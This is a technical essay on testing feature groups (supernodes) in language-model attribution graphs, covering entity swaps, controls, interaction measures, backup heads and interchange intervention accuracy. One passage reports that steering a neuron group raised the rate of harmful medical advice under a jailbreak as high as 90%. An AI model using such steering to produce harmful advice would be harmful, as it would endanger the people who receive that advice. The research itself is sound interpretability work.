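The exact value of 0.7% for the random control's best-of-three rate isn't reliable, because it conflicts with the 4.6% success rate for single random sets. A 4.6% rate means about 338 successes in 7,350 runs. Each pair has only three runs, so at least 113 of the 2,450 pairs must have a success, and the best-of-three rate can't be below 4.6%. The two figures probably come from different scoring rules. Correcting this wouldn't close the gap, since the best-of-three rate at the default strength could be at most 13.8%.

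### Two different groupings, nearly the same score

Birardi and Paulo also compared automatic and human groups, with Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. The automatic groups produced "Austin" for 40 states and the human groups for 38. (The groups to suppress were automatic in both conditions, because human annotations existed only for Dallas.)

A difference of two states is little evidence of which grouping is better. The test amplified an average of four features per run with the human groups and 96.5 with the automatic groups. If two such different sets of members can pass the same test, passing it is weak evidence that either set has the right members.

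The control results depended heavily on whether the features kept their automatic labels and could be split into the seven combinations. Amplifying the 21, 100 or 200 most influential Dallas features as one block worked for 3, 6 and 1 of the 49 states, respectively. In an earlier version that allowed both, the success rates were 63%, 69% and 82%, compared with 82% for the full automatic method. Birardi and Paulo discarded that version because the control was supposed to work without the labels.

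The earlier version had both labels and extra attempts, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the labels of the human supernodes but kept the seven combinations and the search, no swaps succeeded, so extra attempts aren't enough if the labels are wrong. I expect the labels matter mainly because they let the method pick out features for the state and capital while leaving out features for the city, which interfere with the swap.

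The experiments also show that suppressing an answer is much easier than replacing it. On US capitals, random sets removed the original answer in 83% of runs, compared with 93% for the supernodes. In the other three domains, random sets removed it more often than the supernodes did. An experiment that only removes an answer is therefore weak evidence about a group, unless a matched set of other features leaves the answer in place.

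Even a successful swap doesn't measure the merging error. The grouped graph should predict how much the probabilities change, but a swap counts as successful as long as a word appears in the text.

### Zeroing and doubling groups

Arora and colleagues tested their 64 neuron groups by setting one group at a time to zero. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowers this to 52.7% and raises "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing the "capital city first token" group makes the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, as if it had found the state without going on to its capital.

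Zeroing most groups has little effect. Of the 25 groups for which Arora and colleagues list results on this prompt, 21 leave "Austin" between 94% and 97%. These groups serve as an informal control, showing that zeroing an arbitrary group doesn't usually disrupt the answer, but they aren't matched to the important groups in size or influence.

A group's label does not always predict its effect on other prompts. Zeroing the "capital city first token" group on a prompt about Los Angeles makes the model answer "California", so this group's effect carries over. But zeroing the "Los Angeles California" group leaves "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only a few points below its level when unimportant groups are zeroed. This effect is far smaller than that of the "Dallas Texas" group, even though the two groups have closely similar labels.

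Steering a single group can also change more complicated behaviour. Arora and colleagues zeroed or doubled one group at a time, which moved the rate of harmful medical advice under a jailbreak from 28% to as low as 0% and as high as 90%.

Patel and colleagues ran a simpler check on 100 questions about the capital of the state or country that contains a given place. Their method found a supernode for the unnamed state or country in 97 of them. Under constrained patching, zeroing this supernode lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling the supernode raised it, whether or not the model was originally right. This again tests only the direction of the effect, but the increase is more informative than the decrease, because many disruptions can lower the probability of a correct answer and few should raise it.

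### Why scaling can't validate a summary

Ablating, negating and doubling a group all scale it, by factors of 0, −1 and 2. Scaling moves the group along a single line through its possible states, and a bad summary of the group can look perfect on that line.

The mean is not a valid summary of the group whose reader computes $y = 2a - b$. If the group's members are naturally at (2, 1), the mean is 1.5 and $y$ is 3, so the grouped graph represents $y$ as twice the mean.

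| Change | $(a, b)$ | Mean | Predicted $y$ | Actual $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Multiply by 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by −1 | (−2, −1) | −1.5 | −3 | −3 |
| Multiply by 2 | (4, 2) | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Move 1 from $a$ to $b$ | (1, 2) | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

The grouped graph is right about every scaling and wrong as soon as the ratio between the members changes.

This holds even if the reader is nonlinear. If $x^0$ is the natural state of the members on a given prompt and $s^0$ is their sum or mean, scaling the members by $m$ changes the summary to $m s^0$. As long as $s^0$ isn't zero, the summary determines $m$, and $m$ determines the output. Some rule based on the summary alone will therefore fit every scaling result on that prompt. Scaling can show that a particular rule is wrong, such as one with an incorrect edge weight, but not that the summary is insufficient.

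Using more prompts would help if one rule had to work on all of them. On a prompt where the members are naturally at (1, 2), $y$ is zero times the mean, which contradicts the earlier rule. But an attribution graph has new edge weights for each prompt, so the conflict never shows up.

The entity swaps have the same limitation. They change several supernodes at once but multiply all members of each supernode by the same factor, so running thousands of swaps doesn't test whether the ratio between members matters.

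### Holding the summary fixed

The invariance condition suggests a stronger test: change the members while keeping the summary constant, and check that nothing downstream changes.

For linear readers it is possible to work out how large a violation to expect. Let $v \cdot x$ be the summary and $w \cdot x$ the reader's input. The reader's weights split into a part that the summary captures and a remainder $r$ that it misses:

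$$w = c\,v + r, \qquad c = \frac{w \cdot v}{v \cdot v}, \qquad r \cdot v = 0$$

Now move the members by $t\,d$, where $d$ is a direction with $v \cdot d = 0$. The summary stays the same, and the reader's input changes by

$$w \cdot (t\,d) = t\,(r \cdot d)$$

For a move of a given length, the change is largest when $d$ points along $r$.

In the example, $v = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $w = (2, -1)$, which gives $c = 1$ and $r = (1.5, -1.5)$. A move of length 1 along $r$ changes $y$ by about 2.1, while a move of the same length that raises both members equally changes it by about 0.7. So the reader is three times as sensitive to the direction the mean discards as to the one it keeps.

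A group with $n$ members has $n - 1$ independent directions that leave a linear summary fixed. The automatic Dallas groups have 57 features on average, which gives 56 such directions, and scaling a group tests none of them. Picking directions at random isn't very effective in a group of this size, because a random direction typically produces only $1/\sqrt{56}$, or about 13%, of the largest possible change. It is better to calculate $r$ from the ungrouped graph's edges and test that direction first.

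In practice, the test would go like this:

1. Record the members' activations and calculate the summary.
2. Choose a new state with the same summary, for example by raising some members and lowering others, while keeping every activation within the range it takes on ordinary text.
3. Set all members to the new state in one forward pass, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Measure the change in the output and in every group that reads from this one.
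5. Repeat with a move of the same length that does change the summary, for comparison.

The last step is needed because an output can also stay the same if the move is too small to matter or the group is irrelevant. It is also necessary to check the downstream groups, since two of them may change in ways that cancel at the output.

If the output does move, the merge is to blame only if the ungrouped graph correctly predicts the change.

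None of the supernode experiments described above includes this test. For a single graph, it would take only one extra forward pass per direction, so I think it would be a good default check for any group that a researcher plans to summarise with one number.

### Swaps from other inputs and changes to subsets

Activations set by hand may never occur in a real run. An interchange intervention avoids part of this problem by copying activations from one real run into another. For example, a researcher could copy the Texas supernode's activations from a prompt about Houston into the Dallas prompt. If the supernode's summary differs between the prompts, the output should change by the amount that the grouped graph predicts. The output should hardly change if the summary is about the same on both, even if the individual members differ a lot.

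*Input swap graphs* describes a systematic version of this for single components. It uses the results of many swaps between inputs to work out what information a component carries, and applies the method to GPT-2 small and to models with several billion parameters. The same approach should work for groups, using pairs of inputs for which the summary matches.

A group's members have to stay the same across inputs, which automatic grouping doesn't guarantee. Birardi and Paulo compared graphs for two different entities and checked whether the features found in both were in the same supernode each time. This was true of 76.6% of the shared features for US capitals, but only 47.5% for book authors. A researcher should therefore fix the list of members on one prompt before swapping in values from another.

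Swaps can also miss failures that the hand-built test would catch. If $a$ and $b$ are equal on every input, swapping the whole group never gives them different values. These missed failures matter only if the grouped graph is meant to predict arbitrary interventions.

Changing only some of the members is another check that takes little compute. If the sum of the activations is a faithful summary of the group, any two subsets with the same total activation should have the same effect when set to zero. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are both 2, zeroing either one lowers the sum by 2. But $y = 2a - b$ falls by 4 when $a$ is zeroed and rises by 2 when $b$ is. Zeroing each member separately and plotting the effect against its activation would reveal such differences, and would take 57 runs for an average automatic Dallas group.

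Birardi and Paulo tried to make the model name Facebook's founder by amplifying either all 67 target features or only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential, with multipliers from 20 to 200. Only the full set ever worked. If the features were about equally active, ten of them multiplied by 200 would add up to more than all 67 multiplied by 20, so a plain sum would be a poor summary of the group. But the 67 features cover several concepts, and such large multipliers may break the model in other ways. The features may also depend on each other, so that no small subset has much effect alone.

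### Activations outside their normal range

Many joint interventions use activations the network never produces. A feature that passes through JumpReLU can't be negative, so multiplying it by −1 always gives an impossible value, and multiplying it by 20 often does too. The network's response may then reveal more about how it breaks than about how it normally works.

There is good evidence that large multipliers disrupt the model's output. In a swap from Ohio to Oklahoma, a multiplier of 20 makes Gemma begin its answer with "AddTagHelper", a fragment of programming code, but a multiplier of 5 works. Of 42 swaps to Oklahoma that failed at 20, 37 worked at 5. When Birardi and Paulo raised the multiplier to 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses, they got no new successes, and at 200 a single common token usually dominated the output.

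They also used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each intervention moved the model's next-token probabilities. In 30 observations on US capitals, no swap succeeded once the divergence reached 12. The sample is small, but it suggests that high divergence is a useful warning sign that an intervention is too disruptive to interpret.

The random control sets also get large multipliers and still rarely produce the target answer, which is fairly convincing evidence against the concern that any large disturbance would have the same effect. The evidence is incomplete because the random sets match the supernodes in number and layer, but not necessarily in the size of the change they cause. It also doesn't show that the group plays the same role at normal activations, since a group that can produce "Austin" at 20 times its usual strength might contribute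 little to the answer at its usual strength.

Another reply is that extreme multipliers often aren't necessary. Most successes found by the search over strengths used multipliers near 2.4 or 6.9, and the median for the human Dallas groups was 2. But the search only ran on pairs that had failed at a multiplier of 20. On US capitals, nearly all of the 72.8% of pairs that succeeded did so at 20, and the experiments don't show how many of those would also work at 2.

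Ameisen and colleagues set features to values outside their normal range because zeroing them often has too little effect. This makes sense for testing whether an edge exists. It is less suitable for testing the size of an effect, because the attribution graph treats the network's normalisation factors as fixed, and large changes to features alter those factors in the real network. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why their replacement model predicts the direction of changes much better than their size.

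To measure merging error, it seems better to start with small changes, such as multiplying a group by 0.8 and 1.2. The researcher can compare the response with both the grouped and the ungrouped prediction, then increase the change until one of them fails. If both fail at the same point, the linear approximation has probably broken down. If the grouped prediction fails much earlier, the merge is the likely cause.

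## Why can a group's effect differ from the sum of its members' effects?

An attribution graph gives each feature its own influence on the output, and a supernode's edge adds up the influences of its members. If the effects are additive, meaning that no member's effect depends on the state of the others, then three features that lower a score by 1, 2 and 3 when ablated one at a time will lower it by 6 when ablated together. Without additivity, the combined effect can be larger or smaller than the sum, as two small functions show.

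Suppose a group has two members, $a = b = 1$, and ablation sets a member to zero. If $y = \max(a, b)$, ablating one member does nothing because the other keeps $y$ at 1, but ablating both lowers $y$ to 0. The single effects sum to 0, while the joint effect is 1. If $y = ab$, ablating either member alone lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, so the single effects sum to 2. Ablating both also lowers $y$ from 1 to 0, so the joint effect is only 1.

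Researchers often call members redundant if they can replace each other, as in the first case, and synergistic if they only work together, as in the second. But these terms aren't used consistently. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that ablating two features from the same biological pathway had less effect than the sum of the single ablations, with a median ratio of 0.74 over 20 pairs. It calls this redundancy, although the result matches the product rather than the maximum. The terms "sub-additive", for a joint effect smaller than the sum, and "super-additive", for a larger one, are clearer.

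### What the cross terms mean

Let $F$ be the output as a function of the members' activations, and let $\delta_i$ be the change to member $i$. To second order, the output changes by

$$\Delta F \approx \sum_i g_i \delta_i + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\, \delta_i \delta_j$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the output with respect to member $i$, and $H_{ij}$ measures how much that slope changes when member $j$ changes. The terms with $i = j$ describe the curvature of each member's own effect, which ablating that member alone already captures. The cross terms, with $i \neq j$, appear only when both members change. Each pair occurs twice in the sum, so the joint change differs from the sum of the single changes by about $\sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\, \delta_i \delta_j$.

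For $y = ab$ at $a = b = 1$, both slopes are 1 and $H_{ab} = 1$. Setting both inputs to 0 changes each by −1. The first-order terms sum to −2 and the cross term adds 1, which gives the correct joint change of −1.

The expansion doesn't work for $y = \max(a, b)$, which has a kink at $a = b$. Near the kink, at $a = 1$ and $b = 0.9$, the slopes are 1 and 0 and the curvature is zero. The expansion then predicts that ablating $a$ lowers $y$ by 1, but $y$ falls by only 0.1 because the maximum is now $b$. The slopes correctly predict that ablating both inputs lowers $y$ by 1, while the measured single effects sum to only 0.1. For the product, the slopes and the single ablations both predict a joint effect of 2 instead of 1. So gradient-based attributions and measured single ablations can fail on different groups.

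For smooth networks, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact formula for the interaction between a component and its bypass, which is everything that reaches later layers without passing through the component. The interaction equals the product of the two changes, weighted by the average curvature of the later layers between the original and changed states. It is zero if the later layers are affine (linear plus a constant) in that region, or if the two effects are otherwise separable.

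Whether a group looks additive therefore depends heavily on the size of the intervention. Multiplying a group by $m$ changes each member by $(m - 1)$ times its activation. Going from a multiplier of 2 to a multiplier of 20 makes the first-order terms 19 times larger and the second-order terms 361 times larger, as long as the expansion holds. A group that looks additive when doubled can behave very differently in a swap experiment.

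Two runs, one with the group ablated and one with it doubled, can also check for curvature. The resulting output changes have first-order terms of opposite sign but identical second-order terms, so their average estimates the second-order part. This estimate doesn't separate the cross terms from each member's own curvature.

Groups with more than two members can also have interactions among three or more of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that a joint effect is exactly the sum of the single effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. An average automatic Dallas group, with 57 members, has about $10^{17}$ such terms.

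### When group scores add up

In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) uses the same expansion to study which units in a network can be replaced. Each such unit is replaced with either a constant or an affine function of the units that stay. One form of neuron merging is a special case, in which a retained neuron takes over the removed neuron's contribution.

Let $S$ be the set of replaced units. On input $s$, let $\delta_s$ be the vector of replacement values minus the units' real activations. The replacement-risk theorem estimates the cost of the replacement as

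$$Q_S = \text{mean over } s \text{ of } \left[\, g_s^\top \delta_s + \frac{1}{2}\, \delta_s^\top H_s\, \delta_s \right]$$

where $g_s$ and $H_s$ are now the slopes and curvature of a loss, or of some other measure of distance from the original output. The estimate is exact if the output is affine in the replaced units and the distance is quadratic. Otherwise it leaves out third-order and higher terms.

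The scores of several groups add up to their combined score if the curvature between different groups is zero. Curvature within a group doesn't affect this, since the group's own score includes it. If so, a researcher can score each group separately and replace the ones that lose the least fidelity. Otherwise, two groups that each lose little fidelity when replaced separately may lose much more when replaced together.

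When the output is affine in the units and the distance is the squared change in the logits (the model's raw scores for each answer), the condition requires units in different groups to have outgoing weights at right angles. Units that look like good candidates for merging often have outgoing weights that point in similar directions, so they are likely to violate it. Suppose two units have the same outgoing weights, of length 1, and each replacement is off by 0.1 with the same sign. Replacing either unit alone gives a squared error of 0.01, but replacing both shifts the output by 0.2 and gives a squared error of 0.04, twice the sum of the individual errors. If the two errors have opposite signs, they cancel and the joint error is zero. The network in this example is linear, so the interaction comes entirely from squaring the error. The same group can therefore be additive in logits but far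 from additive in squared error, probability or accuracy.

To measure how badly the condition fails in practice, Asiaee drew random blocks of 32 units from the last hidden layer of a small image classifier, 50 blocks for each of three seeds. The diagnostic for each block is the size of the off-diagonal part of the curvature matrix divided by the size of the whole matrix, where size is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The mean ratio was 0.849.

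Squaring the 85% ratio gives the off-diagonal share of the sum of squared entries, which is about 72%. The 85% itself is not the share of curvature that lies between units. A 32-unit block has 992 off-diagonal entries and only 32 diagonal ones, so a typical off-diagonal entry is a bit under a third the size of a typical diagonal one. Each cross term is fairly small, but there are so many that ignoring them is risky if most of them shift the result in the same direction.

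One remedy is to replace some of the units, recompute the scores in the reduced network, and then replace more. Asiaee reduced the layer from 256 units to 128 in two steps instead of one. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the reduced network gives the same answer as the original, rose modestly, from 0.584 to 0.614. The KL divergence between the two networks' outputs fell from 0.710 to 0.597. At 128 units, a different score based on logit changes reached an IIA of 0.675, so the choice of score mattered more than recomputation did.

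The replacement values can also interact. When Asiaee chose the best constant for each unit separately, the constants worked poorly together. Refitting them jointly reduced the problem.

### Testing every pair and every subset

In a small enough circuit, researchers can measure interactions directly instead of estimating them from curvature. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shrinks circuits by training a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, while removing edges between attention heads and MLPs. The group members in these tests are edges rather than features, and ablating an edge means replacing its activation with the one from a contrasting prompt.

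Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset, 5,952 in total. Eleven of the 19 had no smaller subset that still performed the task. Seven of the other eight could lose one to three edges and still perform it, and the eighth needed only 3 of its 12 edges.

A separate experiment ablated every pair of edges in 48 runs, using 169,476 ablations. Every circuit had at least one interacting pair, and the median across circuits was 7.4 interacting partners per edge. Among the strong interactions, 87% were sub-additive, as in $y = ab$. Senthil Kumar's explanation is that one ablation can remove much of the model's preference for the correct answer, leaving less for the next to remove.

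Whole circuits can still behave the opposite way. On a task of choosing between two names, removing the entire circuit lowered median accuracy from 0.99 to 0.52, about the level of guessing. Yet in the median case, only 15% of edges lowered accuracy by 0.05 or more when removed alone. Part of the difference arises because accuracy doesn't change until the model scores the wrong name above the right one. Even so, dropping every edge with a small individual effect would discard most of the circuit.

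All of these circuits come from models whose weights were changed by the adapter, so the interaction counts may not hold for ordinary models. Checking this directly on circuits of matched accuracy in the original weights would take a median of 55 times as many pair ablations. Among the circuits matched to the 19 enumerated ones, even the smallest has 68 edges, which is far too many to test every subset.

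Some evidence suggests that interactions matter less for ranking components. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured 184 pairs among the 30 most important neurons of Llama-3.2-3B, and 43 pairs among the top 20 of Qwen3-4B. The total interaction on a prompt had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the shortfall of the single-neuron effects, so the paper treats interactions as noise and ranks neurons by adding up their scores. This is reasonable for a first ranking. But with only 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.2 is also compatible with a fairly strong relationship, and a method that ranks neurons well may not accurately predict the size of a joint effect.

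### Backup components

The best-known super-additive groups contain backup components, which do little until another component fails. The standard example is the GPT-2 small circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, play a large part in writing the correct name to the output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removed all three heads and measured every other head's direct contribution to the margin, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's.

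| Source of contribution | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 known backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Total margin, including other parts of the network | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers contribute 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowers it by only 0.28. The known backups compensate for 1.11 of the loss, and the other heads compensate for slightly more, 1.17. Some of the other heads' compensation probably comes from negative heads, which normally lower the correct name's score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the strongest negative head lowers the margin by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already found that negative heads and backup heads compensate through different mechanisms.

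To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backups at their original outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered the margin by 1.30, while the effects of removing each of the eleven components alone added up to only 0.67. When the researchers weakened the name movers by 25%, 50% and 75%, the backups compensated a little more each time, so a mild intervention doesn't avoid the problem.

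This behaviour occurs in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer can make another compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found compensation in several models across the whole range of pretraining text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

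A head classified as a backup does not necessarily interact with the heads it backs up. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from another prompt, instead of zeros, and measured the effects of the four backups that most resemble name movers. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. The effect of another backup rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated.

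Backups can be hard to find before grouping. Gong and colleagues prove that scores based only on a component's activation, slope and single-ablation effect in the intact model can't always distinguish a fully dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Attribution graphs have the same problem because they describe the intact run. Pruning may therefore remove a dormant backup before it can be grouped.

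They measure each candidate's ablation effect twice, with the primary group present and with it removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. This growth reflects the candidate's interactions with every subset of the group, without testing each subset separately. In GPT-2 small, a known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution score from the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the method responds to which heads are missing rather than to damage in general.

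Two simpler measurements on the intact model ranked the known backups about as well: how closely a head's activity tracks that of the name movers (93%) and how strongly it attends to the correct name (96%). But the attention measurement only helps a researcher who already knows what name movers do, and removing the heads chosen by shared activity matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely.

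Failing to account for backup isn't necessarily a merging error. A graph that uses the name movers' direct contributions to predict the effect of removing them gives a drop of 2.52 instead of the actual 0.28. It makes the same prediction whether it shows them as three nodes or one, so merging doesn't cause the error.

### An interaction measure for groups

Let $D(S)$ be the drop in the output when a researcher ablates the set $S$. The interaction of a group $G$ is its joint effect minus the sum of its members' single effects, and dividing by the total size of the effects makes groups comparable:

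$$I(G) = D(G) - \sum_{i \in G} D(\{i\}), \qquad J(G) = \frac{I(G)}{|D(G)| + \sum_{i \in G} |D(\{i\})|}$$

$J$ lies between −1 and 1 and is zero for an additive group. Dividing by only the sum of the single effects would fail for $\max(a, b)$, because that sum is zero. If every effect is close to zero, $J$ is mostly noise and a researcher should report only $I$.

| Group | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | $I$ | $J$ |
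|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y = \max(a, b)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $y = a + b$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $y = ab$ | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.33 |
| Name movers and backups (Gong and colleagues) | 1.30 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Circuit heads and all other heads (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | 3.68 | 6.19 | −2.51 | −0.25 |

The 0.32 is correct only if none of the eleven single effects is negative; otherwise it would be lower. The last row treats the 26 heads of the name circuit as one member and GPT-2 small's other 118 heads as the other. Ablating the circuit reduces performance by 4.75 and ablating the other heads reduces it by 1.44, but ablating everything reduces it by only 3.68. Once the circuit is ablated, the remaining heads push the output towards the wrong name, so ablating them too improves performance.

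A large positive value suggests that members can substitute for each other. This is a good reason to keep them in one group and to look for further backups outside it. But an edge in the grouped graph shouldn't just be the sum of the single effects, because that would predict too small a drop when the whole group fails.

A **large negative value** has several possible causes. The members may all be necessary for one step, and then merging them makes sense as long as the edge accounts for their smaller joint effect. They may also be consecutive steps. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in all 36 pairs of one head that suppresses the repeated name and one head from the groups that supply it with information. Merging such a pair hides a step of the computation, so the two heads should usually stay separate. In the last row of the table, the cause is a set of heads whose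 effect changes sign, which is a strong reason not to merge.

A $J$ near zero doesn't show that a merge is safe. The reader $y = 2a - b$ is additive, but the mean is a bad summary for it. The functions $\max(a, b)$ and $\min(a + b, 1)$ agree whenever each member is either 0 or 1, so they have the same $J$ at $a = b = 1$. Yet the sum is an exact summary for $\min(a + b, 1)$ but not for $\max(a, b)$, which gives 0.5 instead of 1 when both members are 0.5. $J$ shows only whether single effects can be added up, so a researcher still has to test the summary by changing the members while holding the summary fixed.

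The value also depends on how the researcher measures the output and what replaces the ablated activations. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared zeroing a circuit with patching it, and the two effects differed substantially in all five cases. A report should therefore state both choices and include a control. *ApproxBrain* (2026) includes a control for a three-neuron walking circuit in a simulated nervous system, where one pair interacts strongly and 24 random pairs from elsewhere in the network have an interaction of exactly zero. Random pairs are a weak control when most neurons don't affect the task, so sets with similar individual effects would be a stricter comparison.

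For an average automatic Dallas group, calculating $J$ takes 58 ablations, one for each of the 57 members and one for the whole group. Testing every pair takes another 1,596. The pair tests are worth doing if the group matters to the explanation, since positive and negative interactions between pairs can cancel and leave $J$ close to zero.

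## What does interchange intervention accuracy measure, and when does it mislead?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions, or swaps, after which the network and the simpler model give the same output. Researchers run many swaps because one success is weak evidence for a grouped graph. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the swaps and the score in papers from 2020 to 2022. In early tests, they looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call this too rigid because a single failed swap meant total failure. IIA gives partial credit, but a partial score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

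### How to compute the score

To test a group $S$, a researcher goes through these steps for each pair of inputs:

1. Choose a base input $b$ and a source input $s$.
2. Run the network on $s$ and record the activations of all members of $S$.
3. Run the network on $b$ with the members set to the recorded activations, and note the output.
4. Run the simpler model on $b$ with the group's variable set to the value it takes on $s$.
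5. Count a match if the two outputs are the same.

If $N_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the swap, $H_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the simpler model's output, and $D$ is the set of pairs, then

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, N_{S \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow s}(b) \,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Interchange intervention accuracy is a weaker test than exact abstraction, which also requires the intermediate groups to agree. Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that the formula uses nothing from the simpler model except its output. Two simpler models with different internal steps therefore get the same score if they predict the same answers after every swap.

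Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) usually compares only the most likely answers, so it can miss large changes in probability. If the grouped graph predicts that "Austin" keeps a probability of 96% but the swap lowers it to 51%, IIA still counts a match because "Austin" remains the most likely answer.

The merging error is the difference in IIA between the ungrouped and grouped graphs on the same swaps, so the grouped graph's IIA alone doesn't measure it. If the ungrouped graph matches the network in 95% of pairs and the grouped graph in 87.5%, the merging error is 7.5 percentage points.

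### Sixteen swaps among four prompts

Suppose a researcher has four prompts, which ask for the continent or the language of Paris or Tokyo, and believes that a group $S$ stores the city's continent. Each prompt can be the base or the source, which gives 16 ordered pairs. The hypothesis predicts a new answer for only the four pairs in which the base asks for a continent and the source is about the other city.

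| Prediction for the answer | Pairs | Network matches |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 4 | 3 |
| Stays the same | 12 | 11 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The IIA is 14/16, or 87.5%. In one of the two failures, the network's output stays "Europe" when it should change to "Asia". In the other, the swap changes the answer to a language question from "Japanese" to "French", although a continent variable shouldn't affect languages.

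This sounds good, but the swap changes the network's output in only four pairs, the three correct predictions and the unexpected "French". A model in which $S$ does nothing is right about the other 12, so it already scores 75%. The hypothesis closes only half of the remaining gap:

$$\frac{87.5 - 75}{100 - 75} = 0.5$$

An irrelevant group gives a similar baseline. If swapping the group never changed the network's output, the continent hypothesis would still match the output in the 12 pairs where it predicts no change, so it would score 75%.

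Four of the pairs use the same prompt as base and source. These swaps change nothing, so they match whenever the simpler model answers the prompt correctly. Without them, the hypothesis scores 10/12 (83%) and the do-nothing model 8/12 (67%).

A balanced choice of pairs better separates the hypothesis from the do-nothing model. If the two rows of the table get equal weight, the hypothesis scores 83%, the average of 3/4 and 11/12. The do-nothing model scores 58%, the average of 1/4 and 11/12, because it is right about only one of the four pairs in the first row, the one where the network kept answering "Europe".

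The test should also include pairs whose answers should stay the same. A group that stored everything about the city would pass on every pair that should change, and only the language questions could show that it stores more than the continent.

### Swapping directions, and swapping from several sources

The procedure above swaps every member of a group. A distributed interchange intervention swaps only chosen directions in the space of activations and leaves everything else as it was. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations on the base and the source, and let $R$ be a matrix whose rows are the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The new state is

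$$h_{b \leftarrow s} = h_b + R^\top (R h_s - R h_b)$$

For a group with two members and the mean as its summary, the direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the base state is $(2, 0)$ and the source state is $(3, 3)$, the distributed swap gives $(4, 2)$. This raises the mean from 1 to the source's value of 3 but leaves the difference between the members at 2. Swapping the whole group gives $(3, 3)$. Both results have a mean of 3, but a reader that computes $y = 2a - b$ from the two members outputs 6 for the first and 3 for the second. Anyone reporting IIA for a supernode therefore needs to say which kind of swap they used.

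Researchers usually don't know the right directions in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $R$ by gradient descent, training it to make the network's output after a swap match the simpler model's. Because DAS trains on the same kind of agreement that IIA measures, the score is informative mainly on held-out pairs.

An intervention can also swap several groups at once, each from its own source. A standard example is a small network that receives four items and decides whether $(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)$, which is true if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. Suppose one group stores the left comparison and another stores the right one, and both pairs are equal in the base. Copying "unequal" into either group alone should change the answer from true to false, but copying it into both, from two different sources, should leave the answer true. Swapping both at once tests whether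 the groups combine as the simpler model predicts, which separate swaps can't show.

### Scores on a shared benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has a track for locating causal variables. Participants submit a location in the network and a set of features that should carry a given variable, and the benchmark scores each submission by IIA on most tasks. It uses only inputs that the network answers correctly. The table lists the best layer's IIA on Llama 3.1 8B, in percent.

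| Variable | Swap the whole state | DAS | Best later submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 62 | 83 | 89 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 64 | 79 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 70 | 79 |
| Position of the correct option | 68 | 91 | 94 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 45 | 65 | 65 |

Reporting the best layer flatters the methods. Averaged over layers, the DAS scores are 6 to 14 points lower.

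The benchmark's balanced pairs help explain the low scores in the first column. For the city variables, half of the base prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about another one. Swapping the whole state tends to succeed on the first half and fail on the second, which gives roughly 50%. If most of the prompts had been about the swapped attribute, the same swap could have scored very high.

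The baseline is different for the carry. Half of the pairs are random, and the swap should change the output in half of those. It should change the output in all of the remaining pairs, so a swap with no effect would score about 25%. The methods average 29% to 33% on Gemma-2-2B, which *MIB* describes as chance level. The Llama results are better but still weak. These models may not have a carry variable, or they may store it in a way that linear directions can't isolate.

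*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the shared task that the later submissions come from. One team submitted two methods that add non-linear functions to DAS during training. These methods gained 6 to 15 points on the city variables and nothing on the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible methods may find features that aren't in the model, and ask for more controls.

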